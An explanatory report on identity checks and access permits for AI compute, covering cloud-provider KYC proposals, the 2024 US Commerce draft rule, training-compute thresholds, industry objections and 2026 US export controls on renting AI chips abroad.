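# Identity checks and access permits for AI compute and models: how they depend on cloud providers, banks and other intermediaries

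## What are identity checks on AI compute, and who carries them out?

Identity checks on AI compute are procedures that suppliers of computing power for artificial intelligence use to establish who their customers are, both before and while they provide the service. "Compute" means this computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments want the checks so they can know who is able to build or run the strongest AI models and, in some cases, keep those models from particular users. They seldom carry out the checks themselves. Instead, they rely on intermediaries, private firms that stand between the authority that makes a rule and the people it covers: chip sellers, data centres, cloud companies, banks and AI developers.

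Some checks lead to an access permit, which is an approval the customer needs from a government or a developer to use a given chip, amount of compute or model. Others only create a record. Banks have long run such checks under the name "know your customer", or KYC, and proposals for AI borrow the name and much of the procedure.

### Compute, and why developers rent it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts over and over as the model works through a body of data. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the number of steps is enormous. Egan and Heim (2023) report in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010. A finished model needs much less arithmetic to answer one request, but a popular one answers a great many. Developers also need chips for the experiments that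 come before a big training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts three uses of compute: research, training and inference (running a finished model).

With 2024 technology, the chips used to train a large model had to be close together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that hold tens of thousands of these chips and need land, power, cooling and network connections. Many developers rent chips because few companies can pay for all that in advance, and large operators run chips more cheaply than small ones. In the most common arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing power over the internet and runs its own software on it. A firm that gives others access to AI chips in this way is a compute provider.

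Large AI companies also rent compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to rent $35 billion of capacity from the cloud company Lambda, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*. The article also lists deals of $45 billion with Nscale, $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX. Google, by contrast, owns a great deal of compute, and it uses part for its own models and rents out part.

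### What a KYC check consists of

The international standard for how banks check their customers comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), an intergovernmental body that has amended its recommendations many times since, most recently in June 2026. A bank first asks who the customer is (identification), then checks the answer against reliable, independent documents or data (verification). If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank also asks what the account is for, and continues to compare the customer's transactions with what it knows of the customer's business.

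A bank that suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime must also promptly tell the state's financial intelligence unit, and may not tell the customer it has done so. If a bank cannot complete the check, it must refuse the account or end the relationship, and must consider making a report. Banks must keep the identity documents for at least five years after the relationship ends, so that investigators can consult them.

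How far these checks go depends on national rules. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counts as a beneficial owner anyone who holds 25% or more of a company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it (*CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs*, 2026). Indirect holdings are added together, so someone with 20% through one holding company and 16⅔% through another has 36⅔% and counts as a beneficial owner. But if five founders each own 20% of a company, nobody reaches 25%, and the bank need only record one senior manager.

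The bank may also accept the company's own statement of who owns it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. A photocopied driving licence can be enough to verify an owner who never appears in person. Since February 2026, a bank may skip the ownership check when an existing company customer opens another account, provided that no doubts have arisen and the bank's own risk procedures do not require a new check. A customer can therefore pass by doing little more than making a plausible statement and attaching a plausible document. "Bank-style" checks for AI would have the same weakness unless they were stricter than what banks generally have to do.

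### One customer, five checkpoints

A start-up might want 2,000 advanced chips for three months to train a model. That is a small order by world standards. By January 2026, global AI compute had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the start-up's chips were as powerful as H100s, it would be using about 1/7,500 of that total.

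The first chance to check identity is when the chips are sold, before the start-up is involved. A chipmaker or dealer can ask who the buyer is and where the chips will go. But the buyer is the compute provider, so the start-up's name is not in the paperwork.

The data centre is next in the chain. Often one firm owns the building and another owns the chips, and more firms can be involved. In the Lambda deal, Hut 8 is developing the site in Texas, Nvidia was reportedly going to hold the lease, Lambda sells the computing service and Anthropic uses it. A landlord in such a chain knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant uses, but it might not know who the tenant's customers are.

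When the start-up opens a cloud account, the provider can ask for its name, owners and purpose, and can then see how many chips it uses and for how long. If the start-up goes through a reseller, a firm that buys access from the provider and sells it on, the provider may know only the reseller.

The start-up then pays the cloud company through its bank, which has probably already identified the start-up's owners. The bank can see the payment, but not whether it was for web hosting or a training run.

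The last checkpoint is the model account. Instead of training a model, the start-up may ask a developer such as Anthropic for access to a finished one over the internet, and the developer can then run its own check. If the start-up does train a model and sells access to it, it becomes a checkpoint for its own users.

The information a regulator would want is therefore scattered. The bank knows who the owners are, the cloud provider knows about the usage, and the chip seller knows where the hardware is, but they don't combine this information in the ordinary course of business.

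### Why regulators look to rented compute

People who design AI rules have taken more interest in the cloud account than in the other checkpoints, mainly because a provider can end a customer's rental of computing power at any time. Egan and Heim point out that an exporter, by contrast, cannot take a chip back once it has left the country or control what the new owner does with it. A buyer can also pool many small purchases into one large cluster.

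The provider also meters the customer's use of the chips, usually billing by the chip-hour. Chip-hours can be converted into the total number of arithmetic operations, which is the measure used for a threshold (the amount of compute above which a check or permit is required). The start-up's 2,000 chips, running continuously for 90 days, come to 4.32 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider can calculate this from its invoices without looking at the customer's code.

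There are also few providers to deal with. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer firms can support the most advanced AI work than there are banks already running know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

That figure measures who owns chips. It does not give these companies' share of the rental market, because they keep many of their chips for their own use. None of the four firms in Anthropic's list of deals above is among the five, so a rule that covered only those five would miss some very large rentals.

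A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider to check it. Google's AI researchers mostly use Google's chips, and Epoch AI mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would like to invest in their own compute. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house use, which is sensible but still leaves a company checking itself.

### Private gatekeepers

Legal scholars wrote about this kind of arrangement long before AI became a concern. The law professor Reinier Kraakman gave it its usual name in *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examined "gatekeeper liability" for private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

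There is an economic reason to enforce rules through intermediaries. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, assumes that people offend when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the probability of detection. Raising the sanction is the cheap way to deter them, but nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. At some point the state has to raise the probability of detection instead, which is expensive. A firm that already does business with the offender can often detect trouble sooner and at lower cost than the police, and it can withdraw its services before any harm occurs.

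Kraakman did not think this justified making everyone a gatekeeper. He set four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full. One is that the misconduct must be serious and that workable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it. Misconduct by a customer abroad whom no court can reach would fit. Another is that private firms must lack sufficient reason to act on their own, which is plausible for a company that earns its living by renting out chips. A third is that legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Compute meets this condition only in part, because names and usage records are cheap to collect but evidence of a customer's intentions is not.

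The remaining condition, and the hardest to meet, is that the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". If the start-up can take its order to a provider that doesn't check its customers, a careful check at the first provider only moves the misconduct elsewhere. Huang makes the same point about banks, noting that wrongdoers can shop around where several gatekeepers compete.

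Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties, which does occur in banking. Huang describes how banks protect themselves by dropping customers who look risky, many of whom already have trouble getting an account. A cloud company could do the same to a small, honest foreign laboratory whose paperwork is untidy.

Kraakman named different kinds of gatekeeper, which Zittrain explains. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A chaperone uses a long, close relationship with the client to watch and influence what the client does. Banking KYC combines the jobs of bouncer and whistleblower, and its continued monitoring partly resembles a chaperone's work.

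### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues instead divide the work by what a compute provider can do. They compare the provider to an airline, which keeps passenger records, verifies identities and denies boarding to some people.

As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model, data and algorithms from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much compute, much of which it needs for billing anyway, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real company. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity, whether the chips are training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules, for instance by lacking a required licence.

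Heim and colleagues would often have the provider share its records with the government only when an authority has legal grounds to ask for them, though they accept that regulators may want automatic reports of very large training runs.

Some of these roles are much harder for a provider than others. Our start-up wants its provider to be a good securer and would pay extra for it. It has no such interest in the provider verifying its work or enforcing rules against it, and a provider that cuts it off loses the income. Enforcement also depends on verification, because a provider cannot act on a violation it hasn't noticed. Heim and colleagues think existing data would probably let providers recognise the type of a large job and measure its size. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, providers in 2024 could not determine finer details, such as which data went into a model or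 whether the developer had run a particular safety test. The scheme's designers described it as a concept for debate rather than a policy ready for use.

### Three kinds of refusal

All of this needs the cooperation of three parties, and any of them may withhold it.

Under the banking rule, a customer that openly refuses to show its documents gets no service, although the rule is harder to enforce when many customers refuse together. A customer may also evade the check by giving false papers or borrowing another person's identity, and the provider then believes that the check has succeeded.

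The intermediary may refuse to carry out the checks, by fighting the rule in court or leaving the market. It can also do the checks only superficially, accepting documents it has reason to doubt and avoiding questions that would lose it the sale. A regulator that sees customers only through the intermediary's records will find this hard to notice.

Finally, the intermediary's home country may never require the check, or may forbid its companies to hand customer records to a foreign government. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. A provider in such a country can legally rent 2,000 chips to a start-up that providers elsewhere have turned away. A foreign government that objects has to control the sale of chips to the provider instead, which doesn't affect chips the provider already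 has.

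## What would a cloud provider have to check before renting out large amounts of compute?

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks on their largest users. They meant the scheme as a starting point for talks with industry, but it is detailed enough to trace the process from application to refusal. A few months later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a broader draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require American cloud companies to identify nearly all their foreign customers, including those who rent a single small server.

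The draft carries out two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, required the Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended this to AI by calling for a report whenever a foreign customer used American compute to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It also covered foreign resellers. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest.

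A proposed rule binds nobody until the Department issues a final version, and it had not done so when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the stated basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. It left the 2021 order in place, so the Department could still finalise the customer checks, but it is unclear whether it has taken any further step. Separate export rules do bind data centres.

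Neither order was meant for American customers. California's legislature tried to include them with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models. The bill would have required operators of big computing clusters to obtain the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer, American or foreign, before the customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

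### Which customers the check would cover

Egan and Heim would check only customers whose compute use passes a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the strongest models of 2023. Only a handful of models had needed that much, and a developer who could spend tens of millions of dollars on training could also cover the cost of complying. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it as better algorithms produced stronger models from the same compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

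A customer may not know in advance how much compute it will need, so the provider would keep a running total of its use and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold, to leave time to finish the check. A customer who reached the threshold before the check was finished would lose access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. An order worth tens of millions of dollars also tends to go through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay.

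The Commerce draft has no minimum size and covers even free trials. Providers would collect basic details from every applicant, work out which were foreign, and verify the identities of those. The Department estimated that this would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting companies, data centres and cloud providers, replied that a different census category, with more than 17,000 entities, fitted the draft's definition better.

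The draft does not count an American company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so a subsidiary with its own data centre abroad could apparently rent out chips there without running the checks.

### What goes into the application

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a company would give the cloud provider proof of incorporation, its legal form, registered address, tax number and articles of association, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider would also collect full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would then check this information against domestic and foreign government registries. Egan and Heim think customers could easily supply most of this information, since their banks ask for the same documents.

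The Commerce draft would require providers to collect less information about the company and more about the account. They would need the customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which it uses the service. The Department left out national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would also have to identify anyone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it, the same ownership threshold banks use.

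Payment details and internet addresses help an investigator trace an attack that has already happened, but a list of directors and their nationalities is more useful for working out who is behind an unfamiliar company before it gets 30,000 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security would largely let each provider decide how thoroughly to check its customers. A provider could write its own procedures, using documents or other evidence, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. A large cloud company with a legal department might welcome that freedom. The Coalition complained that a small one would not know when it had done enough, and could face a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation if its checks fell short.

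The customer would also have to say what it wants the compute for. Egan and Heim ask only for a general description and admit that providers would find it hard to verify. But a provider can at least compare the description with the order. If a customer says it wants to run a finished model but asks for thousands of tightly networked chips, the provider has reason to ask why.

Subletting is harder to deal with, because the person using the chips may never speak to the provider. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into the details of any sublease. The Commerce draft treats American resellers as providers, with the same duties. It would make American suppliers responsible for their foreign resellers. A supplier could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an adequate identification programme, and would have to send the Department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request.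 If the supplier received evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its programme, the supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The Coalition pointed out that resellers guard their customer lists closely, because a supplier who saw the list could sell to those customers directly. A supplier might therefore have to vouch for checks on customers whose names the reseller won't share.

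### Warning signs, reports and refusals

Egan and Heim want the government to define "high-risk" profiles, and they want providers to report any customer who fits one. In the simpler tests, the provider would check whether the customer is on the US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations under export restrictions. It would also check whether the customer comes from a country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

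Other signs need judgement, such as money from an unclear source, a request for much more compute than today's leading models need, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and a director who currently works with a research institute there. The last sign would flag many ordinary scientists. This does less harm in a reporting scheme than it would if the sign were a ground for refusal, though a cautious provider might well refuse such customers anyway.

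In Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider could still accept a customer it had reported. It would turn customers away in narrower circumstances, such as when a customer would not explain its funding or had not completed the check by the time it reached the threshold. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to change its export rules so that a provider would need a licence to rent above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules.

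Under the Commerce draft, a provider that could not verify a foreign customer might refuse the account, or allow limited use under extra monitoring while it kept trying. If it still could not verify the customer, it would have to apply its own written rules on when to close the account. Those rules would also have to offer some remedy to honest customers who failed the check.

After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could also forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers from a whole country, if there were reasonable grounds to link them with a pattern of cyberattacks from American servers. The Secretary would first have to consider the damage to American firms and legitimate business.

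Under a separate reporting rule in the draft, a provider would have to tell the Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts. The Department planned to define such models later through technical conditions, probably including an amount of compute. Until then, the 2023 order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

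The Coalition answered that providers cannot see what their customers run, and asked to rely on the customer's own statement. That would cost providers little, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false statement.

### Records, and what providers tell each other

Both plans would require providers to keep records. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's plan, providers would describe the evidence each customer gave, how they checked it and how they resolved any discrepancy. They would keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, whereas banks must keep theirs for five years. Each year a provider would certify that it had updated its programme and tell the Department how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Egan and Heim's plan would also require records of refusals, so an investigator could see whether a customer had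 tried several providers before one accepted it.

A provider would not usually know that another had refused a customer. A customer could also split its order among several providers to keep each part below the threshold. Bank customers split cash transactions in the same way to avoid the reports that American banks had to file on amounts above $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made this a crime.

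Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information to catch this, but competitors who exchange customer details may break antitrust law. US authorities have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, so a carefully designed scheme might also be lawful. With a technique called private set intersection, two companies could find the names that appear on both their customer lists without showing each other the rest. But the names have to match, so a customer who used a different shell company at each provider would go undetected unless the lists also included the real owners.

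A regulator would still need a way to find providers that weren't doing the checks. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks, rewards for employees who report violations, and substantial fines. They cite American banks, which largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

### How a provider would measure use

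The conversion from chip-hours to operations follows a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the largest number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that rate the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. A customer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, would pay roughly $140 million.

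The start-up renting 2,000 chips for 90 days would reach 6% of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁵, the start-up would trigger the 50% warning after about 72 days and finish at 62%, so it would not need a check.

An invoice shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not utilisation, the share of the chips' peak capacity that the customer used. At 30% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take 93 million chip-hours, and at 50% they take 56 million. A regulator could avoid disputes over utilisation by telling providers to assume full use. The threshold would then be 28 million chip-hours, and some customers would reach it well before they had done 10²⁶ operations.

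The peak rate also depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles the rate on older Nvidia chips and multiplies it by 4.4 on the newer Rubin chips. A provider that doesn't know which format its customer uses could misjudge the peak rate by the same factor.

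Not all the compute on an account goes into one model, either. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run, because developers run experiments first. A rule would also have to set the period over which providers add up a customer's use. Without a time limit, even the start-up would reach 10²⁶ operations after four years of steady rental, though it might never have trained a large model.

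### What a training threshold misses

Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and SB 53 (a later California law on large models) all set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Information that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggests that this threshold is too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replying to an OpenAI proposal for limits on how fast AI companies advance. It disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification from Anthropic.

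Some of those models had advanced the frontier, but providers would not have reported them under a scheme that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

There had been earlier signs that size was a poor guide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI used less compute in the first stage of training GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, because it was short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of the threshold because they foresaw that better algorithms might force regulators to lower it.

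Anthropic now supports a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change may affect it more than most of them.

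The lower figure changes which customers a cloud provider has to check. On the chips in the example, 10²⁵ operations take 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A customer with 30,000 chips gets there in under ten days. Many more companies can afford that, and some will rent from providers much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. Each reduction in the threshold weakens Egan and Heim's argument that the scheme would involve only a few rich customers, nearly all of them far from the threshold.

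Commentators disagree about how much danger this leaves. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov is less alarmed. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but the strongest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov roughly estimates that a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, even with methods three times as efficient as those Anthropic used. If that is right, the old threshold would still catch an attempt to match the best models, at least until methods improve again.

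A regulator might prefer to measure what the model can do. Kaplan argues for combining several measures, including capability tests on finished models and outside auditors working inside the AI companies. Kaplan also shows why pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, fails as a gauge of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, but o3 scored higher on an index of overall capability, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

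A cloud provider can't measure any of this because it doesn't have the customer's model, but it can still use the amount of compute a customer rents to decide whom to identify. Anthropic would exceed almost any threshold on total rental, whatever the size of its individual training runs. The threshold is most likely to miss an unfamiliar company that rents a modest cluster and trains efficiently.

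### Industry's objections

Cost was the one complaint that cloud companies could quantify. The Department had estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey in which banks reported that a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One of its members thought a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. A bank's full review takes more work than most of what the draft requires, so the true cost probably lies between the two sets of figures. But the fixed cost of building a system would burden small firms most, and most of the Coalition's members are small or medium-sized.

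Egan and Heim would set a threshold so that only a few customers of a few very large providers need checking, which leaves a small web host with nothing to do. The Commerce Department's draft covers everyone. The Department instead offered flexibility, and would let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme by agreement. In the US Chamber of Commerce's response, Voci (2024) asked the Department to drop the identity checks or, failing that, to scale them to a provider's size and risk.

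Both groups also objected for privacy reasons. The Coalition worried that people under repressive governments who depend on anonymous services might lose access if they could not safely identify themselves. Voci warned that European regulators already distrusted American cloud companies because of US government access to their data, and that new identity files could endanger the agreement that lets personal data flow across the Atlantic.

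Egan and Heim reply that a provider can run their scheme from billing and order data without looking at a customer's code or files. This protects the customer's work but not the privacy of the directors and owners whose home addresses and identity numbers would be stored in another company's database. The Department's answer was to limit which employees could see the records, and it believed European law would allow the collection.

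Foreign customers could avoid the checks by choosing a provider outside the United States. Voci feared that this would benefit Chinese cloud companies, which the Chamber accuses of selling below cost to win market share. Egan and Heim agree that this is a real risk if the United States acts alone. They propose persuading other countries to adopt the same checks, and threatening to withhold American chips if necessary. Voci instead proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting allies. That would save a great deal of paperwork, but evaders could then avoid the checks by registering shell companies in exempt countries.

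The last objection was that identity checks don't stop criminals. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers, since attackers can use stolen accounts and false papers. The Coalition and the Chamber both preferred programmes that detect suspicious behaviour, for instance by comparing an account's activity with its past use. The Department partly accommodated them by offering to exempt providers with a good enough abuse-prevention programme. The Coalition thought the terms were so vague and demanding that qualifying might cost more than the identity checks.

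The objectors have a good case on ordinary hacking. Voci cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another. An attacker that fast can abandon a rented server long before anyone looks up who rented it. But a customer training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks or months and has to keep paying for them. That gives the provider time to ask who the customer is, and it can still switch the chips off if the answer turns out to be false.

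## What do US export rules demand of data centres that rent out AI chips?

The 2024 draft dealt with American cloud companies, whereas data centres abroad come under export controls, the laws the US government uses to decide which foreigners may receive American technology. Since 19 November 2026, these controls have covered some renting as well as buying. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of compute to companies from China or 21 other countries. The seller therefore has to find out who the data centre's customers are to know whether a shipment needs a licence.

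BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it now. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and deciding whether to change it.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they could not buy

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they take delivery. A Chinese company could still use the chips by renting time on them in someone else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale cites this advice in a client note, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

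More data centres then opened in countries near China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but there was less reason to smuggle chips when renting them looked legal.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the spread of chips worldwide through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could import chips without limit, while countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100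 chips by default, and up to twice that if it made security commitments to the United States.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally removes most of it. In the meantime, BIS warned suppliers that a data centre training models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" that the chips might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Ordinary commercial rental still appeared to be lawful.

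Dropping the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure how much of the 2023 restriction survived. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) adds that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never removed this requirement. But BIS also told genuine data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So in the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could apparently rent an H100 from a local data centre, although buying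 one required a licence.

### How much compute needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies when a data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

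BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data centre can do this calculation from its contracts and a list of its chips, without knowing how heavily or for how long the customer uses them. A Chinese customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend crosses the threshold as written.

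The export threshold of 758 chips is far below the training thresholds in the last section. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 758 chips would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.1 million a month. If the start-up with 2,000 chips had a Chinese parent, it would be at more than two and a half times the export threshold. Even the Diffusion Rule allowed a customer to receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

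An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several buildings. BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system, and a digital link is enough. If an operator pools 400 H100s in Tokyo with 400 in Frankfurt, they count as 800. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at all three. Order-splitting exploits the same gap in Egan and Heim's scheme.

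Once an operator rents more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, any further advanced chips for that data centre need a licence, even those it plans to rent to other customers, such as a German car maker. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider serving covered companies from separate facilities.

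### Which customers count

A company is covered if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the licence requirement, at least on paper, because the rule covers access "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the requirement extends to a data centre whose customer comes from elsewhere but trains models for a covered company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Read broadly, providing models could include a foreign developer merely selling a Chinese company access to a finished model. The data centre would then have to know who its customer's customers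 are, and the chip seller would have to find this out from the data centre.

Under the one exception based on use, no licence is necessary if the covered companies use the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video in an app or the next product in an online shop. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exception depends on the data centre knowing what its customer runs on them.

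### Who must get the licence

The seller needs the licence if it knows about the restricted use when it ships the chips. If the use changes later, the duty passes to whoever has the chips.

Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s to serve European companies. The seller can ship them without a licence under this control, but must warn the buyer that a later change may require one. A year later, the operator signs a contract to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company. Although the chips stay in Norway, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, one of the three kinds of transaction that export law covers. The operator must therefore get a licence first, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An American operator in Norway would also need one, since there is no exception for foreign data centres that US companies run. The same requirement applies if the chips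 are built into foreign-made servers.

The control does not apply to data centres inside the United States. Chips that stay in the country have not been exported, as National Law Review points out, so a Chinese company can rent 800 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24. The 2024 draft would have required the provider to identify that customer.

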